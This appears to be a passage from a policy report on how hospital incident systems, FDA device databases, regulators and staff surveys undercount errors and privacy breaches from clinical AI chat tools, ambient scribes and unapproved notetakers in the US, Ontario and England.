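*N* is the number of AI-assisted notes, *h* is the share that lead to harm or a near miss, *r* is the share of those events that staff report, and *m* is the share of those reports that mention AI. Suppose staff write 100,000 AI-assisted notes, one in 1,000 leads to harm or a near miss, and staff report half of those 100 events. Half is roughly the share of harm events that hospitals captured in the government's review of Medicare patients. If 2% of the reports mention AI, we would expect one such report, with a 37% chance of finding none.

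If half of the reports mentioned AI, we would expect 25 to do so, and finding none would be strong evidence that the tools were safer than assumed. The absence of such reports is therefore informative only if staff usually mention AI when it contributes to an incident, and VA has no evidence that they do. If the chat tools have caused any harm, the record makes them look safer than they are. It also makes clinicians look more error-prone, because the tools' mistakes count as theirs.

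### The scribe that VA monitored

VA was stricter with another tool that writes notes, Ambient AI Scribe, which it was testing and had classified as "high-impact". Under rules from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as health and safety. Agencies must test such tools before using them, assess their likely impact, monitor their performance and provide human oversight.

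VA did not apply the label to the chat tools, although most of the clinical prompts in the app did a similar job. A doctor could record a consultation, paste the transcript into Copilot Chat and ask for a note. The note might be almost the same as the scribe's, but none of the scribe's safeguards would apply.

VA's AI leaders told the inspectors that using the chat tools was like using a search engine, and stressed that users were responsible for the results. The inspector general called the comparison flawed because a search engine finds links to existing pages, whereas the chat tools write new text. The difference also matters for the oversight record, because a doctor can paste an AI draft unchanged into a note they would still have to write themselves after reading a web page.

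After the January memo, a VA official defended the department by saying that "clinicians only use AI as a support tool" and that staff always make the decisions about care, according to Nextgov's *VA's AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says* (2026). VA considered the scribe high-impact even though clinicians review its drafts too, which weakens the argument that a chatbot's draft note is not a principal basis for any decision because staff make the decisions. VA's 2025 inventory of AI uses also had a category for tools presumed to be high-impact but found not to be, and according to Nextgov, VA put none of its 367 entries there.

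Monitoring the tools differently also distorts any comparison between them. Suppose the scribe and Copilot Chat make the same number of errors. Monitoring finds 40 of the scribe's, and nobody looks for Copilot Chat's. A manager comparing the two records would see 40 errors for the scribe and none for Copilot Chat, and might move staff from the monitored tool to the unmonitored one.

The inspectors themselves used Copilot Chat to review interview transcripts and other evidence. They disclosed this in an appendix and described how they had checked the output, which is information that VA's records don't provide about clinical notes. They argued that their use was not high-impact because AI was not the principal basis for their decisions. VA makes a similar argument, but it is more persuasive for a report than for a medical note that another doctor may act on.

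### Fast access and the response to the report

VA's leaders told the inspectors that they had put rapid access ahead of safeguards they considered impractical. One said the aim was to "minimize unnecessary levels of bureaucratic oversight" and to let staff manage the risks at the lowest sensible level of the organisation. Federal policy encouraged this. In an April 2025 memorandum, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to remove unnecessary requirements that held back innovation. The strategy that the Department of Veterans Affairs (2025) drew up that autumn lists wider access to AI tools as the first of its five priorities and includes transparent and effective governance under the fifth.

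There is a good case for giving staff access to chat tools. Task & Purpose reports that VA GPT saved its users an estimated two to three hours a week. Without an approved tool, some staff would probably have used private chatbots, which would have put patients' data at more risk and left VA with even less of a record. The teams responsible were also too small to review every prompt. The National AI Institute, which coordinated VA's health care AI together with the Chief AI Officer's team, had three staff, according to the January memo from the VA Office of Inspector General.

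But VA could have given staff the tools quickly and still tracked their use. The same federal memorandum requires risk management proportionate to the expected risks. Some useful steps, such as bringing in the National Center for Patient Safety, would not have delayed the release much. The centre's AI lead recalled only one meeting about AI with the office that oversees the institute, and further attempts at contact did not lead to a joint working group.

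The January memo had some effect. VA gave the centre a place on a subcommittee that assesses AI, and the centre planned to work with the Defense Health Agency to add an AI category to the next update of the reporting system. It also planned to look for AI's contribution when investigating the causes of incidents, and to teach staff how to recognise and report AI-related events.

The June report recommended that VA define which clinical uses are allowed, consider applying the scribe's safeguards to the chat tools, and include AI in its existing patient safety programmes. VA's head of health care agreed with the second and third recommendations and agreed in principle with the first. The target date for all three is April 2027.

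The planned guidance covers testing before deployment, continuing monitoring, training, and penalties for inappropriate use. The penalties may deter some careless use, but they could also discourage clinicians from admitting that AI helped with a note that turned out to be wrong, just as fear of punishment kept Australian nurses quiet about their workarounds. Fewer clinicians would then be willing to use VA's new category.

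The online summary of the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* listed all three recommendations as open in June 2026. Bureaucracy Times reported that VA's chief technology and AI officer announced his departure in March, before the report came out, and that the head of health care, who signed VA's response and agreed to the deadline, resigned effective July 6. VA could still meet the deadline under a new head of health care.

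### Pennsylvania's incident reports

A search of another large incident system did find reports involving AI. Pennsylvania's Patient Safety Authority (2025), which collects reports from health care facilities across the state, examined a limited sample. In most of these reports, AI had helped to prevent or detect a problem. For instance, it had spotted findings on scans that a person had missed, or warned staff that a patient was about to get out of bed, though the warning often came too late to prevent a fall.

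The authority found very few reports that described AI as a cause, but did not publish a count or percentage. In one kind of case, AI had misread an image. In another, a new monitoring program sent staff so many notifications that they reportedly took longer to notice an urgent one.

The authority warns that its data may understate the problem. Analysts may miss AI's involvement if the reporter does not write "AI" or the product's name, and staff may not know that a device uses AI. A wrong recommendation may also go unnoticed until much later.

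Pennsylvania's results make the absence of AI from VA's incident reports less reassuring. The inspectors searched for any mention of AI, so the search should also have picked up any reports of AI helping a patient, and VA's inventory listed hundreds of AI uses that it had adopted or was exploring. If the reports never mention AI even when it works well, the lack of reports linking it to harm is weak evidence that it is safe. The comparison is imperfect because the two searches may have used different terms, and VA may have fewer of the bed monitors and similar devices that appear in Pennsylvania's reports.

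### AI in the FDA's device database

The FDA's database of harm and malfunction has an advantage over VA's incident system because each report concerns a particular product, so researchers can pick out the reports about devices that use AI. This would not normally help with general-purpose chat tools, which companies don't sell as medical devices, but it does show how much researchers can learn from a count of AI reports.

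*Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* found that the standard terms for devices include no AI-specific codes. Its researchers had to screen reports by hand because language-processing software was not accurate enough. The international codes for device problems don't separate AI either, and one category, A11, covers both ordinary programs and AI systems, according to *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. A frozen screen and a wrong diagnosis could therefore be filed under the same heading.

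Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* found at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 about devices on the FDA's list of AI products. At least 115 of them, or 8%, mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. That figure doesn't measure the share that AI caused, because a software fault may have nothing to do with AI, and a report may describe an AI error without using any of those words.

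At least 16 reports described Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors as failing to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed the reports and concluded that the device had missed only one abnormal rhythm. It attributed some of the others to the display of data, and had told the FDA that "user confusion" caused some incidents. The company has an interest in that conclusion and did not fully explain every case, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the reports describe a rhythm or pause that the device really missed.

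An earlier study of 266 events involving AI devices had a similar result. Problems acquiring the data the AI needed accounted for 82% of the events, and device problems, including problems with algorithms, for 11%, according to Macquarie University's *AI enabled medical devices raise safety concerns*. Problems with how people used the devices made up a larger share of the events that harmed patients. An evaluation limited to faulty algorithms would miss many of these harmful events.

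| Reports examined | How researchers can find AI | What they found | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| VA's incident system, searched by the VA Office of Inspector General | Mentions of AI | None | An AI category and labels on AI-written notes |
| Pennsylvania's incident system | Mentions of AI or a product's name | Very few that describe AI as a cause | The share of all reports |
| FDA database, searched by Reuters | The FDA's list of AI products | 115 of 1,401 mention software, algorithms or programming | Whether AI contributed |
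| FDA database, 266 AI events | Events involving AI devices | 11% involved device problems, including algorithms | How many involved the algorithm itself |

None of these sources gives the number of uses, so none can provide a rate of harm. *From model failure to system harm*, a review of the wider evidence, also found no single estimate of AI-related harm that used a denominator.

The reports also lack basic details. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) linked AI devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. None gave the event's location, 73% omitted whether the reporter was a health professional (compared with 43% for medical devices in general), and 32% omitted the event's date (compared with about 22%). The location and the user matter especially for AI, because a model that works well in one hospital may do badly with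 another's patients.

A few products account for most of the reports. A machine that identifies microbes and a home blood glucose monitor account for 594 of the 943, or 63%. According to the paper's text, fewer than five devices account for more than 98%, but the four largest product categories in its table add up to 82%. Either way, most AI devices have few reports or none. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found adverse event reports for only 36 devices, 5.2% of those it examined.

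Babic and colleagues caution against treating the products with the most reports as the most dangerous, since their makers may be more diligent about reporting. A product with few reports may still be dangerous. One remote monitoring system had only two, but both described a failure to send emergency alerts to the right people.

### When the outcome decides the category

Filing a case by its outcome can hide AI's role in the VA's incident system. The FDA's database ties each report to a device, so filing by outcome there can make the device look responsible for harm it did not cause.

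Babic and colleagues found two reports classified as deaths, both concerning the glucose monitor. In the first, the caller said the death was unrelated to the device. In the second, the patient had many health problems and nothing indicated that the device had played a part. Another report, classified as an injury, involved a heart scan analysis that wrongly gave a patient a negative result. The manufacturer traced the error to an analyst, not the software. Some of the glucose monitor's reported malfunctions were also caused by users' mistakes, such as using expired test strips.

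A count based only on the categories would therefore include two deaths that probably had nothing to do with the device. But it would also be a mistake to exclude every report of human error, because a confusing display or poor instructions can lead users into errors, and the FDA's rules include user error among the possible factors in a reportable event.

The TruDi Navigation System, which guides surgeons' instruments during sinus operations, shows how hard it is to interpret a rise in incident reports. Reuters found that the FDA received eight reports about the system in the roughly three years before its maker added AI in 2021, and has received at least 100 since. The later reports describe at least ten injured people. Two patients who had strokes are suing and allege that the AI contributed. TruDi's current owner says the reports show only that the system was in use when something went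 wrong.

The increase is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that the AI made surgery more dangerous. Surgeons may have used the system more often after 2021, and the period after the change was longer. The reports don't give the number of operations in each period, so they aren't enough to compare the two rates.

Even complete, correctly filed incident reports would miss some AI failures. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that tells each of 100 patients that they have an 80% chance of a disease, when only 30 of them have it. The device is badly wrong overall, but no single result proves it, because any one healthy patient could be among the 20% expected not to have the disease. Failures in VA's chat tools could be just as hard to detect. If Copilot Chat tended to leave out why earlier doctors had stopped a drug, each omission might look like one doctor's oversight,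 and someone would have to compare many notes to see the pattern.

### What an AI category would change

Some US health systems have added an AI option to their incident forms or are adding one. Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026) describes two examples. At MedStar Health, staff can indicate that a possible safety problem involves AI. Duke Health, which manages more than 100 algorithms, is introducing a similar flag and has opened an inbox for problems that are not safety events. It also has clinicians who understand AI help review some of the reports.

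Raj Ratwani, who directs MedStar's human factors research centre, called the flag "a weak solution". Staff often don't connect a problem with the AI behind it, so they won't select the flag. In the kidney example, the second doctor has no way of knowing that VA GPT summarised the earlier visits. MedStar therefore plans to test its AI tools regularly, which does not depend on anyone noticing a mistake during care. Pennsylvania's Patient Safety Authority asks people filing reports to write "AI" and the product's name in their descriptions.

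A flag is still worth having because it is easy to add and will catch some cases, particularly if investigators also ask the author of a faulty note whether AI helped write it. But the first counts will be easy to misread. In the earlier calculation, 100,000 notes led to 100 events, and staff reported 50 of them. If VA's new category raised the share of reports mentioning AI from 2% to 20%, the expected number of recorded AI incidents would rise from one to ten, even though the number of events had not changed.

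## Unapproved notetakers in Ontario and England: incidents that surface by accident

VA at least knew which chat tools it had approved. When clinicians use an unapproved notetaker, their hospital may discover it only by luck. One hospital in Ontario found out because the tool emailed a summary of a confidential meeting to people on the invitation list.

### How the tool joined the meeting

On 23 September 2024, doctors at the hospital held online hepatology rounds, a meeting about patients with liver disease. Otter.ai, a general-purpose transcription tool that the hospital had not approved, joined the call and recorded it without notice. The Otter.ai account belonged to a physician who had left the hospital in June 2023.

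The details come from the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025), a letter that the province's privacy regulator sent to the unnamed hospital on 27 October 2025. The events were as follows:

1. While working at the hospital, the physician used a personal email address in the meeting group, against hospital policy.
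2. After the physician left, the organiser did not remove that address, so the meeting stayed in the physician's personal calendar.
3. In September 2024, the physician installed Otter.ai on a personal device, and the tool gained access to the calendar.
4. The tool followed the link in the invitation, joined the rounds and recorded a discussion of seven patients, including their names, diagnoses and treatment.
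5. After the meeting, it automatically emailed out a summary and access to the transcript. The recipient list had 65 names.

The law professor Teresa Scassa notes in *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach* that the physician no longer attended the rounds, but the software attended as the physician's agent. The old invitation had apparently caused no trouble for 15 months because people rarely turn up to meetings at a former workplace, but the tool needed only a calendar entry to join.

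The hospital discovered the recording through the email. Scassa presumes that one or more recipients reported it, and the letter mentions no log review or security alert. In its revised policy, the hospital asks staff to check participant lists for AI tools, so Otter.ai may have been visible during the meeting, though nobody removed it in time.

### What the hospital could and could not recover

The hospital asked all 65 people on the list to delete the email, and 53 replied that they had deleted it or never received it. The other 12 appeared to have left the hospital. The letter does not give their leaving dates, but if any of them left before the meeting, the physician was not the only former colleague still on the list.

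Otter.ai's copy was harder to remove. The physician confirmed removing all hospital material from personal accounts and devices, but did not respond when the hospital asked them to have Otter.ai delete its copy. Thirteen months after the meeting, the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario was still recommending that the hospital make the request itself.

The hospital also reported that, as far as it knew, the tool had not used any other hospital invitation in the physician's calendar. The letter does not explain how the hospital checked. If the tool had joined another meeting without emailing anyone, the hospital would probably have needed the physician's account or the company's records to find out.

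The hospital reported the breach on 17 December 2024, 85 days after the meeting, and wrote that day to the five patients who were still alive. It sent a copy of the letter to the estate trustee of one of the two patients who had died. The other had no known trustee, so the hospital put the letter in that patient's electronic health record.

To prevent a repeat, the hospital introduced new training, a stricter policy and a firewall that blocks Otter.ai and similar tools on site. The firewall would probably not have stopped this recording, since the account holder no longer worked there. Some of the commissioner's recommendations addressed the cause more directly. The commissioner recommended that the hospital audit how it removes departing staff from its systems, including calendar invitations, and require the host of any online meeting about patients to admit each participant from a virtual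 lobby. The commissioner also recommended that the privacy office contact the outside company immediately in future breaches, and that the hospital's governance of AI scribes include ongoing testing and a way to make complaints. The hospital was asked to report on its progress by 27 January 2026.

A meeting lobby would help keep out a tool that joins as a separate participant, if the host recognises it, but would not stop a doctor who attends legitimately and records the meeting on a phone.

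### What a silent tool would have left

If the tool had recorded the same meeting without emailing anyone, an outside company would still have held information about seven patients, but the hospital would have had no incident to report.

Known incidents involving shadow AI are therefore a biased sample. A recipient could recognise the Ontario breach just by seeing that a stranger's software had summarised a private meeting, but recognising a clinical error in a note requires knowing what the note should have contained. The table shows what a hospital would probably learn in four situations, inferred from how these tools work.

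| What the unapproved tool does | Who could notice | What the hospital would probably record |
|---|---|---|
| Emails a meeting summary to participants | Any recipient | A privacy breach |
| Keeps the summary in a private account | Someone checking the participant list | Nothing |
| Drafts a note with a diagnosis the patient does not have | The patient, if they read it | A correction, or a complaint about the clinician |
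| Drafts a note that leaves out an examination finding | The clinician, if they remember it | Nothing, or later a clinician's mistake |

A hypothetical example shows how large the bias could be. In one year, unapproved notetakers at a group of hospitals cause 10 privacy breaches like Ontario's and put 100 clinical errors into notes. The hospitals discover eight of the breaches but only four of the errors. Privacy breaches therefore make up two-thirds of the known incidents but only one in 11 of the actual ones. If the vendor switched off the automatic emails, known incidents could fall from 12 to about four while the tools kept recording the same meetings, and the hospitals might attribute the drop to their new AI policy.

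Privacy breaches are over-represented only compared with clinical errors. Many breaches must also go unnoticed, because a doctor who records patients on a private phone has no reason to tell the hospital.

Even the Ontario letter covers only privacy, not whether the summary of the seven patients was accurate. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, files the letter under an incident about transcription services leaking workplace discussions. But accuracy is also a reasonable concern. Scassa warns that general-purpose transcription tools may transcribe drug names and other medical terms less accurately than tools designed for clinics.

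Ontario's auditor general identified clinical errors by AI scribes by examining tests that did not depend on a patient or doctor happening to notice a mistake. According to Ars Technica's *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026), scribes recommended by the provincial government transcribed two simulated consultations and regularly produced incorrect, incomplete or invented information. Two conversations are too few to estimate an error rate, and the audit provides no direct evidence about unapproved scribes because the tests used recommended ones.

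### England's warning about scribes already in use

In April 2025, government guidance encouraged clinicians in England's National Health Service (NHS) to use ambient scribes. On 9 June, Alec Price-Forbes, national chief clinical information officer at NHS England, which runs the service, sent a letter advising caution, according to Digital Health News' *BMA warns GPs on the ‘substantial’ risks of AI scribing tools* (2025). The letter described non-compliant scribes as "still being widely used in clinical practice", some on free trials, as Mind the Product's *NHS clamps down on unregistered AI scribing tools* reports.

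Free trials can leave a gap in the record because a hospital can often find software through its contracts and invoices, and a free trial may produce neither. The letter is good evidence that non-compliant scribes were in use, but "widely" doesn't provide a number to use as the denominator of a rate.

At the time, a scribe that summarised consultations had to be registered as at least a Class I medical device, the lowest-risk class, which suppliers certify themselves. The hospital or practice also had to assess clinical safety and data protection before using it, according to a summary for GPs by SSLMCs, a local medical committee organisation. The British Medical Association, the doctors' trade union, told practices to pause using scribes if they were in any doubt. It also said practices still had to check a scribe that came bundled with other software.

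Three days after the letter, Wes Streeting, then health secretary, said he had heard anecdotally of clinicians using AI to record notes before their practice or hospital had adopted it. He did not encourage this, but took it as a sign of how much they disliked typing notes.

The letter made the local NHS organisation or the individual clinician liable for using a non-compliant scribe, according to HSJ's *NHSE orders trusts to halt 'safety risk' AI projects* (2025). This may have stopped some risky projects. One NHS trust abandoned a planned trial of a large American supplier's scribe over compliance concerns, according to HSJ's undated *Trust halts launch of AI tool that lacked NHSE-required sign-off*. But a trust can only cancel a trial it knows about, and doctors who use free accounts in private may keep quiet, like the Australian nurses who feared punishment. The Ontario hospital's new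 training, which warns individuals of fines of up to $200,000, could also discourage disclosure.

### What a self-certified registry adds

NHS England opened a national registry of scribe suppliers on 16 January 2026. It had 19 suppliers at launch, according to NHS England's *NHS backs AI notetaking to free up more face-to-face care* (2026). Digital Health News' *NHSE to launch national ambient voice technologies registry* reports that Price-Forbes called the registry a "tactical response" to the NHS's use of the technology.

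"Self-certified" means suppliers declare their own compliance and submit documents to support it. In its notice inviting applications, *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry* (2025), NHS England asks suppliers for evidence of benefit in the NHS, a completed assessment against NHS technology standards, a plan for monitoring safety after launch, and an account of the model's accuracy and bias. Suppliers also send videos of up to three minutes demonstrating each function. A central procurement team checks that the application is complete and gives feedback on the videos. Suppliers are responsible for keeping their documents up to date.

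Registration adds to the oversight record. If a registered scribe puts the wrong drug in a note, an investigator can find out what the supplier claimed about its accuracy and how it planned to monitor the scribe. Suppliers must also explain how their scribe connects to the electronic health record. A connected scribe can put its draft straight into the right patient's record, which avoids the copying and pasting that breaks the trail between systems.

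But the team does not test the scribes, and NHS England does not endorse the suppliers. One aim in the notice is to enable monitoring of real-world use and outcomes. The public page, NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry*, listed 30 suppliers on 8 October 2026, but it does not show how many organisations use each scribe or how many incidents have involved one. It also leaves all assurance to local NHS organisations.

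*AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that 27 scribes were in use in England. That number fits the registry's growth from 19 suppliers to 30, so it may be a count of registered suppliers rather than a measure of use. If so, it could include scribes that hardly anyone uses, and it would exclude any unregistered scribes that clinicians use.

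The registry also lists companies, while approval depends on the workplace. A GP could open a personal account with a registered company and use its product in a practice that has never assessed it and does not know it is being used.

NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, written for the people who introduce these tools in hospitals and practices, lists use outside an employer's supervision as a risk but states that it is not meant for individuals who use unauthorised applications. It recommends audits of clinical notes and reviews of incident reports, using data collected independently of the supplier. A hospital can plan those checks for a scribe it has introduced, but it would have to find the notes from an unapproved scribe before it could audit them.

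Labels would help, but clinicians have to add them. According to NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, when a scribe does not connect to the record system, a clinician can add a suffix to the entry to show that AI scribing software produced it. The suggested suffix is "Audio Dictation" and a code number, so a search for "AI" would miss it. A clinician using an unapproved scribe would also have little reason to add the suffix.

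A list of approved suppliers also doesn't remove the reasons for workarounds. Layla McCay of the NHS Confederation, which represents health service organisations, warned that some lack reliable wifi or have systems incompatible with scribes, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NHS urges sector to take advantage of AI scribes*. A doctor whose approved scribe keeps losing its connection may well try an unapproved one on a phone.

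### When the definition of compliance changed

On 29 July 2026, Britain's medical device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, narrowed its rules on which scribes count as medical devices. Under its *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), a scribe is not a device if its maker intends it only to transcribe or summarise a consultation, draft letters or suggest codes from what people said, and a clinician reviews the result. A scribe intended to suggest diagnoses or treatments is still a device. Software that summarises a meeting between clinicians does not inherently have a medical purpose, so a tool used as Otter.ai was in Ontario would probably fall outside device regulation in Britain.

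This affects the record because device law requires makers of medical devices to monitor their products after sale and report serious incidents to the MHRA, but does not require this of makers of scribes that are not devices. NHS safety standards still apply to those scribes, and staff can still report problems through local incident systems, which feed a national one. But detecting and reporting errors then depends more on clinicians, who may not realise that a scribe caused them.

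The Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* argues that the change could make risks harder to identify, and calls for systems to detect harm. It also objects that similar tools may face different rules because companies market them differently. In one of the MHRA's own examples, two scribes have identical functions, but one counts as a medical device because its maker claims that it "guides diagnosis". The regulator might then hear about only that scribe's errors, much as VA monitored its scribe but not its chat tools.

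The old rule offered only limited protection, though. Suppliers certified Class I devices themselves, and registration did not guarantee that anyone read the output. Fortune (2025) described a patient whose record contained a false diagnosis from an AI tool classed as low-risk. The rules required a clinician to review the tool's output, but the practice apparently added the errors to the record without correcting them.

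The new definition also makes compliance hard to compare over time. In June 2025, a scribe that summarised consultations was non-compliant if it lacked Class I registration. The same scribe could now meet that part of the rules without changing. A fall in the number of non-compliant scribes after July 2026 would not, by itself, mean that clinicians had switched to safer ones.

NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter sent with the MHRA on the day of the change, lists duties for NHS boards, including clear arrangements for reporting incidents and continued monitoring of risks. The letter contains no figures on unapproved scribes or on harm.

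### Errors that patients noticed

Some of the best-known clinical errors by AI scribes in England came to light because patients read their own notes. Healthwatch England, the official patient watchdog, collected 44 accounts from the public for *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) and heard several stories of patients finding errors that a health professional had missed.

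In one case reported by Stanciuc, a test result read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a type of nerve damage that occurs in multiple sclerosis. The scribe dropped the word "null", and the patient was told they had the condition. Another scribe recorded that a doctor had told a patient to keep taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. A third left out a consultant's instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine medicine.

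Patients are much more likely to notice that a note lists a disease they do not have or a drug they have never taken than that it omits the reason for a test or gets an examination finding wrong. One person who wrote to Healthwatch England had spotted a misdiagnosis because they were a health professional. The provider eventually corrected it but told the patient it was a typo. If the provider's records also call it a typo, nobody searching them for AI errors would find it.

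Patients may also not know that their clinician used an AI scribe. In an April 2026 YouGov poll for Healthwatch England, nearly 90% of the 2,795 people with an appointment in the past year were unaware of any AI scribing. Many of their clinicians were probably not using a scribe, so the poll does not measure secret use. But a patient who does not know about the scribe will naturally blame the doctor for a mistake in the note.

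The 44 accounts cannot be used to calculate an error rate. People who felt wronged were probably more likely to write in, so the accounts alone could make scribes look more dangerous than they are. One person reported that a clinic letter was more accurate than earlier ones. Healthwatch England considers it unclear whether scribes make more or fewer errors than clinicians writing their own notes.

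Doctors who use scribes report frequent errors when researchers ask them. In *Ambient AI in Primary Care*, a survey of British GPs in August 2025, 45 of the 141 scribe users (32%) saw errors often or always, including 20 who reported errors with significant to critical implications. Still, 55% of the users rated the notes as better than standard ones. These doctors had noticed the errors and could presumably correct them, so the figures do not show how many reached patients' records. But they suggest there are many more errors than the few cases in the news.

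England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) announced an investigation into hospital scribes in August 2026, according to HTN's *Investigation launches into use of ambient voice technology in hospitals* (2026). It had found signs that the routes for recognising and reporting AI incidents were not yet mature enough to give confidence that new risks were being identified. According to HSSIB's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals*, the investigation will focus on acute hospital care for adults, which leaves out GP practices, and the report should appear in summer 2027. The investigators have asked patients, families and staff to contact them directly, which could uncover cases that no incident system has recorded.

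## Counting shadow AI: surveys, network data and software detection

Incidents such as the Ontario recording show that some clinicians use unapproved AI tools. A hospital also needs to know how many do so, and how often, to judge how much its logs leave out. Researchers and companies have tried to find out by surveying staff, monitoring network traffic and searching work computers for AI software. Surveys of health workers alone give headline figures from 17% to 67%, largely because they count different things.

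### What the main surveys asked

Petersson and colleagues, at Halmstad University, analysed Swedish doctors' written accounts of using AI. Wolters Kluwer's *Shadow AI* presents a survey of US hospital staff. The company sponsored the survey and sells its own AI reference tool to clinicians. *Generative artificial intelligence adoption and the future of the primary care profession* (Blease, Garcia Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest of three annual surveys of UK general practitioners (GPs). The researchers, most of them at universities, recruited GPs through Doctors.net.uk, a professional network. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) covers the public and employees in general. The University of Melbourne collaborated on that study with KPMG, a professional services firm that advises companies on AI.

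| Survey | Who answered, and when | What they reported | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petersson and colleagues | 357 Swedish doctors who already used AI, December 2023 to January 2024 | How AI had changed their work and why they used it, in their own words | Purposes and reasons, but no percentage |
| Wolters Kluwer | 256 health care providers and 262 administrators, December 2025 | Whether they had met or used an unapproved AI tool at work | 17% had used one |
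| Blease and colleagues | 1,004 UK GPs, January 2026 | Any purposeful use of generative AI in clinical practice | 52% had used it |
| Gillespie and colleagues | More than 32,000 employees in 47 countries, November 2024 to January 2025 | Use of AI at work, including use against the employer's policy | 58% used AI, and 44% admitted breaking policy |

Only the Wolters Kluwer survey measures the share of health workers who have used an unapproved tool. The Swedish researchers had not set out to study shadow AI, and their questions did not mention approval. They noticed only while sorting the answers that doctors were describing tools their employers had never bought, and then restarted the analysis. Counting those answers would give the number of doctors who happened to mention such a tool, which could be far below the number who used one.

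The 17% of respondents who admitted using an unapproved tool in the Wolters Kluwer survey is probably an undercount, because some staff hide their use and others may not know that a tool is unapproved. Only 9% of providers had helped to write or review their organisation's AI policies, and 21% did not agree that the policies were clearly communicated. The report also gives a figure of 57%, which adds the 40% of respondents who had encountered an unapproved tool but not used it. Quoting that figure as the share of users, rather than the share who have come across shadow AI, more than triples the admitted rate.

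The British 52% has the opposite problem, because it includes approved tools. ChatGPT was the most popular, with 351 users, or 35% of all the GPs surveyed, and 24% used Heidi Health, an ambient scribe. Some GPs used both, and a practice could have approved either.

It is also unclear what "unapproved" means in a practice with no policy. *General practitioners' adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Blease, Hagström and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the previous year's survey, 85% of GPs said their employer had not encouraged them to use generative AI, but only 3% said their employer had prohibited it. Most British use is therefore probably neither encouraged nor prohibited. Shadow AI could include much of the 52% if it means any use without explicit approval, but would include very little if it means use that breaks a ban.

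GPs who reported a ban on AI were more likely to use it than GPs who did not. Only 35 GPs reported a ban, and the ban may have come after the use, for example if a practice discovered a partner pasting letters into ChatGPT. GPs who use AI also have more reason to check whether it is banned.

The trend in the British surveys is more reliable than the level. Each survey asked a similar sample the same core questions, and use rose from 20% in 2024 to 25% in 2025 and 52% in 2026. But the respondents were GPs who used the website and chose to take the survey in return for a £7.50 voucher. About 9,400 GPs logged in while the survey was open and 1,004 completed it, so GPs interested in technology may be over-represented.

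The global study covers all industries. According to its website, Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events*, 58% of employees intentionally use AI at work, and a third use it weekly or daily. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) quotes further results: 70% used free public tools, 42% used tools from their employer, and 61% had avoided revealing their use. If the 44% who admitted breaking policy are a share of AI users, as the website's summary suggests, they make up about a quarter of all employees (58% × 44%). Employees can also break policy without using an unapproved tool, for example by pasting a confidential file into an approved one.

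A second American survey from December 2025 shows how much the results depend on the question asked. The research firm Black Book found that 58% of 136 front-line health staff had used generic AI tools for work in the past month, and 39% used them at least weekly, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Shadow AI goes ‘mainstream’ in healthcare*. The 58% figure is more than three times the Wolters Kluwer figure from the same month. But Black Book's examples of generic tools include Copilot, which many hospitals provide, so some of these staff may have been using a tool their employer had given them.

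Among the 92 leaders in that survey, 54% were very or somewhat confident that most AI use went through approved channels. Both results could be true. If a hospital's approved AI scribe drafts thousands of notes a week, most of the hospital's AI use is approved even when half the staff occasionally open ChatGPT.

Some surveys count organisations rather than individual users. *Most health systems deploy AI tools without formal IT approval* (Gliadkovskaya, 2026) reports a survey by Imprivata, a login software company, which found that nearly three-quarters of health care organisations at least sometimes deploy AI tools or agents without formal approval from the IT department. A hospital with 10,000 staff would count even if only one department had skipped the process once. The result still shows that some unapproved AI comes from organisations' own decisions rather than from individual clinicians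 acting alone.

### The reasons clinicians give

Almost half of the people who admitted using unapproved tools in the Wolters Kluwer survey said they wanted to work faster. One in three said their organisation had no approved tool or the approved one lacked a function they needed. Among the providers who admitted using unapproved tools, 26% said they were curious or experimenting, as did 10% of the administrators. Those last percentages come from very few people. About 44 of the 256 providers surveyed (17%) admitted using unapproved tools, so the 26% represents around a dozen.

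The Swedish doctors gave similar reasons. They used ChatGPT to keep up with research, as well as for second opinions and patient letters, and several had programmed their own tools to see what AI could do. Petersson and colleagues argue that the practice persists because doctors benefit immediately, while their organisation bears most of the short-term risk. The British results fit this account, since 70% of the GPs who used AI said it had reduced their workload.

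Clinicians' uses of AI also vary with their job. In the 2026 British survey, 47% of locums who used AI did so for help with possible diagnoses, compared with 21% of the partners who own and run practices, though only 66 of the users were locums. Partners more often used it for letters and for notes during consultations. Locums fill in temporarily, often at several practices, so a practice may know least about the clinicians most likely to use AI for help with diagnosis.

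Lack of approval discourages some people. In *Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists*, Bagla, Hanna and colleagues (2026) surveyed clinicians who care for inpatients at a large American teaching hospital that had not endorsed any AI tool for them. Of the 18 who did not use AI, seven said this was partly because the tools were not endorsed or not available through the hospital's systems, and 14 said they preferred other resources, such as the research database PubMed.

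### Knowing a user and being one

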